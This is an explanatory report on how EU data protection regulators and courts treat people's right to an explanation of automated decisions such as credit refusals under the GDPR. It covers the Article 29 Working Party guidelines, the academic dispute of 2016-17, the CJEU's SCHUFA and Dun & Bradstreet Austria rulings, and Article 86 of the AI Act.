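# Regulators' guidance on explaining AI decisions: the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB and the UK ICO

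## The GDPR rules on automated decisions and the dispute over a right to explanation

Data protection regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom have published guidance on how organisations should explain automated decisions to the people affected. The standard example is an online loan application that software scores and refuses without anyone at the lender looking at it. What can the applicant find out about the refusal, and what can they do about it?

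The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive that left each member state to write its own law. The GDPR binds organisations directly, with fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In a lending decision, the lender is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and the applicant is the data subject, the person the data are about. The UK kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU but has since replaced the article on automated decisions.

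### What the applicant can learn and do

Three GDPR provisions require information about automated decisions, in almost identical words. When a lender collects data from a loan applicant, Article 13(2)(f) requires it to give the information at that time. When the data come from somebody else, such as a credit reference agency, Article 14(2)(g) allows the lender a month at most. Under Article 15(1)(h), the applicant can ask for the information at any time, including after a refusal. All three provisions cover the existence of automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for the data subject. For a loan applicant, those consequences might be a refusal or a higher interest rate.

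Article 22 restricts automated decisions themselves, rather than only requiring information about them. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such processing includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as in credit scoring.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's data protection regulators, illustrated this limit with two online loan applications in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). In the first, a human decides whether to lend based on a computer-generated profile, so Article 22 does not apply. In the second, Article 22 applies because an algorithm decides and the applicant receives the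 answer without any meaningful human assessment beforehand.

A lender may still leave the decision to software in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) requires the lender to provide safeguards that at least let the applicant get a human to intervene, express their point of view, and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must itself contain suitable safeguards. Article 22(4) sets tighter limits on the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

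Article 35 applies before anybody has asked for a loan. A controller whose plans are likely to put people at high risk must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a documented study of the risks and the measures against them. Article 35(3)(a) makes a DPIA compulsory for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions. Because this provision omits the word "solely", the Article 29 Working Party concluded that the duty extends to decisions in which a human takes part. The GDPR does not oblige a controller to publish its DPIA, so the applicant may never see it.

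None of these articles expressly gives the applicant a right to an explanation of the refusal. Recital 71 repeats the three safeguards of Article 22(3) and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". A recital is an introductory paragraph of an EU law that guides the interpretation of the articles but is not binding by itself.

### The regulators and the force of their guidance

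The Article 29 Working Party was an advisory body of the national data protection authorities, named after the article of the 1995 directive that created it. The GDPR replaced it with the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which consists of the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. At its first meeting, on 25 May 2018, the Board endorsed the Working Party's guidelines on the GDPR, including those on automated decisions. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance on explaining AI decisions in May 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

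Such guidance is not law, so a lender does not break the GDPR merely by departing from it, and a court may read an article differently. But the authorities that wrote the guidance also investigate complaints and impose fines, so a lender that ignores it should be able to defend its own reading of the regulation.

In the *Legal framework* part of its 2020 guidance, the ICO accepts that recitals are not binding but concludes from Recital 71 that a right to an explanation after the decision is "implicit in Articles 15 and 22". Legal scholars had by then been arguing over that inference for four years.

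### What an explanation can be about, and when it can come

Part of the argument was about what the word "explanation" meant. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, drew two distinctions that later writers either adopted or attacked. An explanation can describe how a system works in general, or it can give the reasons for one particular result. And a controller can give it before the decision (*ex ante*) or afterwards (*ex post*). Applied to their own example, credit scoring, the distinctions yield four combinations:

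| | The system in general | This applicant's result |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the decision** | The types of data that count, the purpose of the score, its possible effect on loan terms | Impossible, unless the model is simple and the lender discloses it in full |
| **After the decision** | The same general information | The applicant's score, the data behind it, and the weight of each item |

A refused applicant mostly wants what is in the bottom right-hand cell. Whether the GDPR grants it was the central legal question.

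### The dispute of 2016 and 2017

The claim that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to explanation came from *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, a short paper for computer scientists by Goodman and Flaxman (2016). In their view, an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. A loan applicant could then learn which features mattered most, and whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority.

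They used a simulation to show why this mattered. Every applicant in it, white or non-white, had the same 95% chance of repaying. The imaginary lender lent only when the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the applicant's chance of repayment was above 90%. In datasets of 500 people, non-white applicants received no loans when they made up less than 30% of the population. Their smaller sample made the estimate for them less certain, and no applicant could have discovered that from their own credit record.

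The legal argument was much less developed. *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (Selbst and Powles, 2017) notes that Goodman and Flaxman first relied on Recital 71, then replaced it with Articles 13 and 14 in a later version. They did not explain how either text created the right.

Wachter and colleagues replied by examining each possible legal basis for a right to explanation. Article 22(3) does not include explanation among its listed safeguards. They argued that Recital 71 could not create the right, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". They also inferred from the drafting history that the omission was deliberate. The European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text of what became Article 22. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed putting it in a recital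 instead, and the final text did so.

They objected that under Articles 13 and 14 the lender has to give this information when it obtains the data, or soon after. No decision exists at that point, so the lender can only describe the system in general terms.

Article 15 posed a harder problem for Wachter and colleagues, since an applicant can invoke it after a refusal. They relied on the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which uses the same terms as the other two articles. Its phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, which makes little sense for a decision the lender has already made. They also looked at how national authorities had applied the similar right in the 1995 directive. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a request to SCHUFA, a credit scoring company. It held that a person could learn which data had gone into the score, but not the weights, the formula or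 the comparison groups, because those were trade secrets. The court also found no automated decision in that case, since the software had only done preparatory work for a human decision-maker. Wachter and colleagues thought the GDPR had left this loophole open, so that even nominal human involvement might be enough to escape the rules.

Wachter and colleagues reached a narrower conclusion than their title suggests. They argued that the GDPR contains a limited "right to be informed" about how a system functions, and that future case law could still establish a right to reasons for a particular decision. They also conceded that the wording of Article 15 alone does not settle the matter.

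Selbst and Powles thought both papers had neglected the most important words in the text. The GDPR gives people a right to *meaningful* information about the logic involved, where the 1995 directive referred to "knowledge of the logic involved". They argued that because the right belongs to the data subject, the information has to make sense to a person without technical training. Because Article 22(3) lets that person contest the decision, the information also has to be good enough to help them do so. For example, a refused applicant should understand enough to judge whether she has a claim for discrimination. Selbst and Powles concluded that this already amounts to a right to explanation, whatever it is called, and that it does not depend on Recital 71.

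Selbst and Powles also attacked the two distinctions. Most trained machine-learning models are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. A full account of the system, together with the applicant's own data, therefore yields the particular result. The distinction between explanations given before and after a decision also weakens, because anybody who has the model and the data can work out the result before the lender announces it. Selbst and Powles admitted that this might mean disclosing the whole model, which trade secrecy could prevent. But they found it odd that Wachter and colleagues dismissed Recital 71 as non-binding and then relied on other recitals to protect trade secrets. They answered the argument from drafting history by saying that negotiators reject proposals for many reasons, and that the drafters may have left explanation out of Article 22 because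 Articles 12 to 15 already dealt with information.

The point about determinism is sound for an ordinary scoring model, but it proves less than it seems to. Selbst and Powles agreed that the GDPR does not require a complete account of a system, and a partial account can be very general. A lender could list every factor it considers without telling the applicant which ones led to the refusal. Their case therefore depends on their reading of "meaningful", since nothing else in it rules out such a list. The timing argument on the other side is persuasive for Article 13 but much weaker for Article 15, the provision on which the Court of Justice ruled in 2025. Both sides could quote the Working Party guidelines in their support.

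Other critics doubted that winning this argument would help the applicant much. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, agreed that the legal basis was shaky, but their main objection was that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation. In a shorter follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they said that ordinary requests for access to personal data had been effective mainly in the hands of journalists and insiders, though they gave no figures for this.

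Bias is particularly hard to detect from individual explanations, because it may show only across all of a lender's customers. An applicant who receives an accurate account of one refusal still cannot tell how the lender treats everybody else. In Goodman and Flaxman's simulation, the pattern is visible only in the aggregate, not in any single file. Edwards and Veale also warned that methods for explaining a complex model usually replace it with a simpler one, which fits typical cases better than unusual ones. If unusual applicants are also the most likely to ask for reasons, explanations will be less accurate for the people who want them. Edwards and Veale acknowledged that nobody had yet studied whether this is so.

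In many disputes, people do not want an explanation. The man who won the "right to be forgotten" case against Google in 2014 wanted an old newspaper link about his debts removed from the search results, and had no apparent interest in why the algorithm ranked it first. Edwards and Veale accepted, however, that an explanation may well help someone overturn an automated refusal of a loan.

They feared a "transparency fallacy" similar to the problem with online consent. People accept privacy policies they have not read, and companies then use that consent to legitimise whatever they do with the data. An explanation that nobody can act on might legitimise automated decisions in the same way. They put more hope in duties the controller must meet before deploying a system, such as the DPIA, and in regulators and civil society groups with the power to examine a system as a whole.

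## The Article 29 Working Party guidelines of 2017 and 2018

The Article 29 Working Party adopted a draft of its guidelines on automated decisions on 3 October 2017, when scholars were still arguing over the right to explanation. It adopted the final text on 6 February 2018, after a public consultation. Under the final text, a lender that wants software to refuse loan applications must find out whether it may do so before the question of explanation arises.

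### Whether the lender may automate the decision

The lender first asks whether the decision is solely automated. It cannot avoid Article 22 by what the Article 29 Working Party called "fabricating human involvement". An employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The lender should record in its DPIA how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

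The guidelines contain no numerical test for meaningful human involvement, such as a share of cases in which staff must depart from the software's recommendation. A lender whose officers confirm nearly every refusal therefore cannot be sure whether its decisions count as solely automated.

Article 22 applies only if the decision has a legal or "similarly significant" effect on a person. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by cancelling a contract or denying housing benefit. A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define. The decision must have the potential to significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, to have a prolonged or permanent impact, or, at its most extreme, to exclude people or discriminate against them. Refusing a loan clearly qualifies, since Recital 71 mentions the automatic refusal of an online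 credit application. Advertising is harder to classify. An advertisement for a fashion shop aimed at women in Brussels will usually fall outside Article 22, but repeated advertisements for high-interest loans aimed at someone in financial difficulty may fall within it.

A lender whose decisions meet both conditions needs one of the three exceptions: necessity for a contract, authorisation by law, or explicit consent. The Working Party read necessity narrowly. Automation is not "necessary" if the lender has another effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal, and speed or efficiency alone does not make it so. However, a business that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to draw up a shortlist. Organisations often rely on their "legitimate interests" as a legal ground for using personal data, but the Working Party ruled this out in a footnote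 for decisions that Article 22 covers.

If no exception applies, the controller "should not proceed". A lender cannot make up for a missing exception by explaining its refusals well. It can still redesign the process with significantly more human involvement, so that the decision is no longer solely automated. It must then meet the GDPR's general requirements, including fairness and a lawful basis.

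### What the applicant has to learn

A lender considers what to tell the applicant only after completing these steps. The Working Party advised controllers to find simple ways to describe the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it. Controllers do not have to disclose the full algorithm, but they cannot use its complexity as an excuse for giving no information.

The guidelines' own example is a lender that rejects a loan application because of a credit score. The lender must be able to explain the score and the rationale for it, even if a credit reference agency did the calculation. It tells the applicant that scoring helps it make fair and responsible decisions. It then describes the main characteristics it considered, where the information came from and why it was relevant. These may include:

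- the applicant's answers on the application form
- the conduct of earlier accounts, including any arrears
- public records of fraud and insolvency.

The lender adds that it regularly tests its scoring methods for fairness, and gives contact details for anyone who wants it to reconsider a refusal.

A refused applicant would learn from this what kinds of information counted, but not which of them counted against her. If she had no arrears and no record of fraud or insolvency, she would still have to guess why she was refused.

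How specific the information has to be depends on which part of the guidelines one reads:

- Under Articles 13 and 14, it must be comprehensive enough for the data subject to understand "the reasons for the decision".
- Article 15(1)(h) concerns the envisaged consequences of the processing, "rather than an explanation of a particular decision".
- In the part on safeguards, people can challenge a decision or express their view only if they "fully understand" how the controller reached it and on what basis.

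These passages are hard to reconcile. The first calls for reasons under the two articles that apply before a decision is made. The second does not call for them under Article 15, the one provision an applicant can use after a refusal. The third makes the right to contest a decision depend on understanding it, which the second does not ensure. Wachter and colleagues could cite the Article 15 passage for their view that the GDPR requires only general information, while Selbst and Powles could cite the other two.

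As a compromise, the Working Party said that a controller answering an Article 15 request should provide general information that is also useful for challenging the decision, notably the factors taken into account and their "weight" on an aggregate level. This is more than SCHUFA, the German credit scoring company, had to disclose under the older law, but it can still mislead. Suppose a lender discloses that repayment history makes up 50% of its score on average, income 30% and time at the current address 20%. An applicant with a clean history and a good income who has just moved house may have lost points almost entirely because of the move. If she relied on the average weights, she would check her repayment history instead.

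The draft was vaguer on these points and gave the applicant less than the final text does. In the draft, the Article 29 Working Party asked only that the information be "meaningful to the data subject", without mentioning reasons. It described Article 15 as implying "a more general form of oversight" and gave no advice about factors and weights in its passage on that article.

In other places the final version is weaker than the draft. An annex to the draft stated that meaningful information would "in most cases require" details such as the source of the data and how the controller built a profile. The final annex only suggests that controllers consider giving them. The draft also recommended a mathematical explanation where experts needed one to verify how the system worked. The final version drops this from its advice on access requests and instead suggests that controllers give independent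 auditors the information they need. A loan applicant could have taken the mathematical explanation to an expert of her choice, but an audit requires the lender's agreement.

Veale and Edwards (2018) reviewed the draft in *Clarity, surprises, and further questions in the Article 29 Working Party draft guidance*. They thought it only partly clarified the right to explanation and perhaps added some confusion. On subjects such as bias and advertising, they found that the Working Party sometimes seemed to extend the rules rather than interpret them. They also found the apparent prohibition on automated decisions unclear. The Working Party answered that last criticism with a much fuller argument in the final text, but the conflict over explanation remains.

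### Human review, impact assessments and audits

The guidelines list explanation among several safeguards that differ in force. Some are duties under the GDPR. Others are the Working Party's advice on how to fulfil those duties, which a regulator may well apply when it investigates. The suggestions in Annex 1, which the Working Party labelled good practice, carry the least force.

| | Duty under the GDPR | Working Party's advice on meeting it | Good practice in Annex 1 |
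|---|---|---|---|
| **Human review** | A way to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision | A reviewer who can change the decision and thoroughly assesses all relevant data, including anything the person adds | A link to an appeals process sent with the decision, a timescale and a named contact |
| **Bias and error** | Fair processing and accurate data | Frequent checks of data sets for bias, continuing while the system is in use | Audits of the algorithm, independent audits for high-impact decisions, contractual assurances from suppliers |
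| **Impact assessment** | A DPIA before high-risk processing | A record of the degree and stage of human involvement | Ethical review boards |
| **Information** | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and consequences | Enough detail to understand the reasons for the decision | Visual and interactive explanations, a way for people to check their profile |

The Article 29 Working Party included one legal requirement among the suggestions in Annex 1, a way for people to give their views and challenge the decision. Article 22(3) requires this when the controller relies on a contract or on consent, so a lender relying on either would break the law if it treated the suggestion as optional and left it out.

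For decisions outside Article 22, such as a loan refusal by an officer who used a score, the Working Party considered it good practice to give the same information about the logic involved. The controller must in any case tell people enough to make the processing fair. The ICO later gave such decisions much more attention.

Kaminski (2019), in *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, treated individual explanations and the wider oversight of systems as parts of one scheme. She argued that the dispute over the individual right had obscured how much the GDPR demands of controllers in general. This partly answers Edwards and Veale, who expected little from individual explanations and more from impact assessments and outside scrutiny. If the two work together, an explanation need not reveal a bias that only an audit could find. But the GDPR requires only some of this oversight. Controllers do not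 have to publish a DPIA, and independent audits are only a suggestion in Annex 1 to the guidelines.

### A prohibition or a right to object

Article 22(1) gives people "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. The Working Party read these words as a general prohibition, which applies whether or not the person does anything. On the alternative reading, a lender may automate its decisions until somebody objects, so an applicant who has never heard of Article 22 has no protection before the decision.

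CIPL argued for the alternative in *Comments by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2017), during the consultation on the draft. CIPL is a data privacy think tank within the law firm Hunton & Williams, which funds it together with 56 member companies. It proposed that people could object before a decision, unless one of the three exceptions applied, and could ask for a review afterwards. Until then a controller could rely on any of the GDPR's legal grounds, including its legitimate interests. CIPL thought a prohibition would hinder useful automation, such as screening for money laundering or sorting job applications, and would push organisations to ask for consent too often.

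CIPL counted receiving "an explanation of how the decision was made" as part of the essence of the right in Article 22, although it opposed disclosing scoring models and source code.

The draft had stated the prohibition with little argument. In the final text, the Working Party defended it from Recital 71, which lists the cases where automated decisions "should be allowed" and so implies that others are not. Annex 2 adds further reasons, several of which meet CIPL's points directly:

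- CIPL argued that Article 22 stands in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, and that people have to invoke the other rights there. The Working Party replied that the same chapter contains Articles 13 and 14, which oblige controllers to inform people who have asked for nothing.
- CIPL pointed to Article 12(2), under which controllers must "facilitate the exercise" of rights under Articles 15 to 22. In its view, nobody can exercise a prohibition. The Working Party answered that Article 22 does contain rights to exercise, namely human intervention, expressing a view and contesting the decision.
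- The Working Party also argued that the exception for consent would make no sense if Article 22 were a right to object, because nobody can consent and object to the same processing.

The argument from consent is weaker than it looks, because under CIPL's scheme a person who had consented could not object in advance, only ask for a review afterwards, so the consent exception would still have a purpose. Annex 2 also does not answer CIPL's argument from the drafting history. The European Commission's original proposal had allowed automated measures "only if" certain conditions applied, and the legislators dropped that wording. CIPL asked why they would have done so if they wanted a prohibition. It contrasted Article 22 with Article 9, which expressly prohibits the processing of sensitive data.

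The Working Party kept the prohibition but narrowed its reach. The draft had required only that an effect be "more than trivial" and worthy of attention. Its examples included a phone company that cuts off a customer who forgot to pay a bill before going on holiday, and a credit decision on the two-hour hire of a city bike. CIPL had objected to the wording and the phone example, and asked for clarification of the bike example. The final text omits all three and adds the example of the employer with tens of thousands of applicants.

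The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took up the question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

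The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone made an automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to tell OQ about the logic involved, and the lender could not do so because it did not have that information. The guidelines require a lender to be able to explain any score it relies on, but this requirement is of little use if the agency keeps its method secret.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that the scoring was itself an automated decision, "prohibited in principle" by the GDPR, where clients such as banks gave it a determining role in granting credit. This settled the main dispute in the Working Party's favour, since a prohibition in principle applies whether or not anyone objects. It also closed the gap, because the company that calculates the score can now be required to give the applicant the information. The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law contained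 a valid exception, which it had seriously doubted.

Much depends on what "determining role" means. A 2023 commentary in Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, pointed out that many lenders automatically refuse everyone below a certain score rather than deciding on the score alone. It is then difficult to tell exactly where the decision is made. The CJEU did not have to settle until 2025, in a case from Austria, how much a lender must explain.

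### The guidelines and Article 22 in late 2026

The EDPB endorsed the guidelines in 2018 and has not revised them. The new guidelines in its annual report for 2025, *Clarity in action*, concern pseudonymisation, blockchain and the Digital Services Act. For 2026, the Board planned a DPIA template and joint guidelines with the European Commission on how the GDPR fits with the EU's AI Act. The Working Party's guidelines therefore still do not cover the SCHUFA ruling.

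Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would make clear that a controller which meets the conditions of Article 22 may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, thought this would weaken Article 22. Its paper *The Digital Omnibus* reported that the amendment no longer appeared in the Council's first compromise draft, and its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal.

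In April 2026 the country chairing the Council presented a second compromise that brought back part of the idea. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the compromise "preserves the structure of the prohibition". But an accompanying recital on decisions necessary for a contract would not require that "the decision could be taken only by solely automated processing". A lender could then rely on the contract exception even if its staff could decide on loans themselves. This would make the Working Party's narrow reading of "necessary" much harder to maintain.

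The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission would follow. The campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, in its *Data Privacy Ranking*, counted more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes tabled by members of the Parliament. Until the institutions agree on a text and it takes effect, lenders in the EU remain bound by Article 22 as adopted in 2016.

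## Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what a court required after an automated credit refusal

The Working Party's guidelines contained conflicting passages, so it was unclear whether people refused credit by software could find out why. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that they can, but left national courts to decide how much detail they get.

### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a customer, known in the case as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company then called Bisnode, which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

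CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court. It had already sent CK a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting", and it argued that a trade secret relieved it of any duty to tell her more. In October 2019 the court found that CK could not tell from this how the company had arrived at her score. It held that Dun & Bradstreet had therefore infringed Article 15(1)(h), or at least had not given sufficient reasons for withholding the information.

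That ruling became final, but CK still received nothing. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough. CK went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which now had to work out exactly what the company owed her. It appointed an expert, who listed four items as the minimum:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
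- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer by comparing her score with others the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

There was good reason to check, because the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal implied that she could not afford 10 euros a month.

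The Vienna court put six questions to the CJEU. It asked what makes information "meaningful", and whether CK must be able to verify the information and use it to contest the decision. It also asked what should happen when verification would expose trade secrets or other people's data, and whether Austria could keep a law that generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business secret. The court did not ask whether Article 22 permitted the automated assessment.

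### How the court derived a right to an explanation

The CJEU began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which differs between languages. The Dutch and Portuguese texts require "useful" information, the Romanian text requires "relevant" information, and the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It interpreted "logic" using the Czech and Polish versions, which refer to procedure and principles. Article 12(1) also requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

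The CJEU relied mainly on the purpose of Article 15(1)(h). Where a decision is solely automated, its main purpose is to let people effectively use their rights under Article 22(3) to express a view and contest the decision. The court reasoned that these rights cannot fully protect people who do not understand the reasons for the decision. Article 15(1)(h) must therefore give them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism worked and the result it produced.

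Selbst and Powles had argued much the same in 2017. In his independent opinion to the CJEU before it ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) cited them for the view that "meaningful information" has to be understood by its function. The court's reasoning also avoids the objection of Wachter and colleagues that a recital cannot create a right, because it uses Recital 71 only to interpret a binding article.

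The CJEU did not answer the argument from the identical wording of Articles 13, 14 and 15, noting only that the three provisions form a whole. If that wording means the same in all three, a lender would seem to owe an explanation of the result before there is one. The sensible reading is that what the lender must explain depends on when it gives the information, but the court did not spell this out.

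### What the controller has to explain

Under the ruling, a person can require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. So if Dun & Bradstreet had told CK about one calculation while the phone operator relied on another, the company had to explain how it obtained the result the operator used and account for the difference between the two. CK could separately demand a copy of the real profile, since it was her personal data.

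The CJEU ruled that a controller cannot answer by simply sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The expert's list would have given CK the formula, but it would not have met this standard without an explanation in plain words.

The person must at least be able to understand which of their data the controller used. For profiling of the kind in CK's case, the CJEU said the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The CJEU offered this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, as a possibility for one national court to consider, so a lender cannot assume it will always be enough.

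Richard de la Tour had argued that the controller should have to describe the criteria and their weighting, and to do so in enough detail for the person to verify that the method led to the result. The CJEU included neither requirement in its holding. It pointed out that people can check the accuracy of their own data under the opening words of Article 15(1). But this would not have resolved the Vienna court's concern, because CK could confirm that her address and date of birth were correct and still be unable to discover that the reasons given to her were not the real ones.

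### The judgment and the guidelines compared

The CJEU cited the Working Party guidelines twice, first referring to their advice that controllers illustrate the consequences of processing with "real, tangible examples". It then relied on their statements that controllers should find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria for a decision and need not disclose the full algorithm. Richard de la Tour used the guidelines more heavily, also quoting the passages on reasons, aggregate weights and complexity.

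Neither quoted the passage that excludes an explanation of a particular decision from Article 15(1)(h), which can hardly survive the judgment.

| | Working Party guidelines | CJEU judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Explaining a particular result** | Passages that conflict | Required on request under Article 15(1)(h) |
| **The algorithm** | No duty to disclose it in full | Sending it is not enough |
| **Complexity** | No excuse for giving no information | No excuse for giving no explanation |
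| **Weights of the factors** | On an aggregate level | Not mentioned |
| **Effect of different data** | An insurer's app that compares fictional drivers, as an example | May be sufficient for profiling |
| **Trade secrets** | No excuse for refusing all information | An authority or court weighs the interests in each case |

The Austrian regulator wrote to the trade association for financial services within two weeks of the ruling. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) warned that a general description of credit scoring would probably not suffice, that the answer to an access request had to relate to the individual case, and that a breach could lead to a fine. It recommended the Working Party guidelines as further help, but a lender that followed only their advice to answer access requests with general information could fall short of the regulator's own standard.

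Controllers must also give people information about automated decision-making without being asked. The Vienna-based privacy campaign group noyb (2025) published a redacted Austrian decision which found that a company had infringed two provisions. It had infringed Article 14(2)(g) by not telling a man about its automated decision-making or the logic involved, and Article 15(1)(h) by not explaining them properly when he asked.

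### What three kinds of explanation tell an applicant

An invented scorecard illustrates how much depends on the form of the explanation. A lender starts every applicant at 500 points and requires 540 for a loan. One applicant's score looks like this:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Base score | 500 |
| Steady income | +80 |
| Recent move | −30 |
| Missed payment | −50 |
| **Total** | **500** |

Suppose a lender's software refuses a woman credit, and the lender first sends her a list of the data categories it used: income, address history and payment record. She can check whether the lender holds the right data about her, but the list doesn't show which item counted against her.

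The lender could add aggregate weights. The three factors can move a score by 80, 50 and 30 points, or 160 in all, so income accounts for 50% of the possible movement, missed payments for 31% and recent moves for 19%. Like any average weights, these could mislead her, because income has the largest weight even though she received the full 80 points for it.

A counterfactual is more useful to her because it shows that the missed payment made the difference. Without it, she would have scored 550 and passed, while without the move she would have scored 530 and still failed. If the record of the missed payment is wrong, correcting it should get her the loan. If it is right, she can explain the circumstances to a human reviewer.

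However, the lender chooses which counterfactual to send. It could truthfully tell her only that she would have failed even without the move, which would hardly help her. The CJEU did not specify which changes in the data a controller has to consider. In a real system with hundreds of factors, the lender would have far more counterfactuals to choose from.

None of the three explanations shows whether the scorecard is fair or lawful. The applicant cannot tell why the pass mark is 540 rather than 500, which she would have met, or whether people who have recently moved repay less often. If members of an ethnic minority move more often than others, the deduction might amount to indirect discrimination. Edwards and Veale had warned that such a pattern may be visible only across many applicants. The few anonymised similar cases that Richard de la Tour suggested for comparison would therefore not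 reveal it.

### How a court or authority weighs trade secrets

A detailed explanation can also disclose part of the model. The applicant can work out from the two counterfactuals that a missed payment lowers the score by 50 points and a move lowers it by 30. If enough applicants compared their explanations, they could reconstruct most of the scorecard, so a lender may have a real secret to protect.

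Dun & Bradstreet had decided for itself that its secret outweighed CK's right. The CJEU ruled that controllers cannot make that decision themselves. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about other people, must give the allegedly protected information to the competent supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and determines how much the person may see. The person should not be refused all information, and the authority or court should choose a means of disclosure that respects the rights of others wherever possible.

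Member states cannot decide in advance that a business secret outweighs the right of access. Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a business secret, and was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The ruling also undermines the 2014 German judgment that let SCHUFA keep its weights and formula secret. A company can still argue that such information is secret, but it must show it to the authority or court.

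Richard de la Tour expected few conflicts, because people are not entitled to technical details that they could not understand. The Vienna court saw a drawback in confidential review, because if only a judge sees the formula, the applicant cannot point out a mistake in it and has to trust the judge or an expert to find one. That is still better than before the ruling, when nobody outside the company might check the formula at all. The judgment leaves it unclear whether a controller must send its secrets to the authority whenever it withholds something, or only once the person complains.

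Courts had already rejected trade secrecy defences outside lending. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. It found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers for suspected fraud was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. It ordered both companies to explain the logic behind automated decisions affecting the drivers' work, and did not accept trade secrecy as a sufficient reason to withhold that explanation.

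### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* applies only to solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to an explanation, which covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final decision. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A credit applicant could therefore ask for an explanation of a loan officer's decision that was based on such a system's output. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

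In November 2024, the Sofia District Court asked the CJEU whether Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a mobile phone customer to find out how the company automatically generated his bills (CJEU, *YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). Automated billing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the case may reveal little about credit decisions.

It is uncertain when applicants can start relying on Article 86 of the AI Act. In July 2026 the EU postponed several parts of the Act. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since the general date of application, 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify credit scoring systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, and until then a lender can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. The timetable has no rule on how the two dates fit together.

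## The ICO and Alan Turing Institute guidance of 2020

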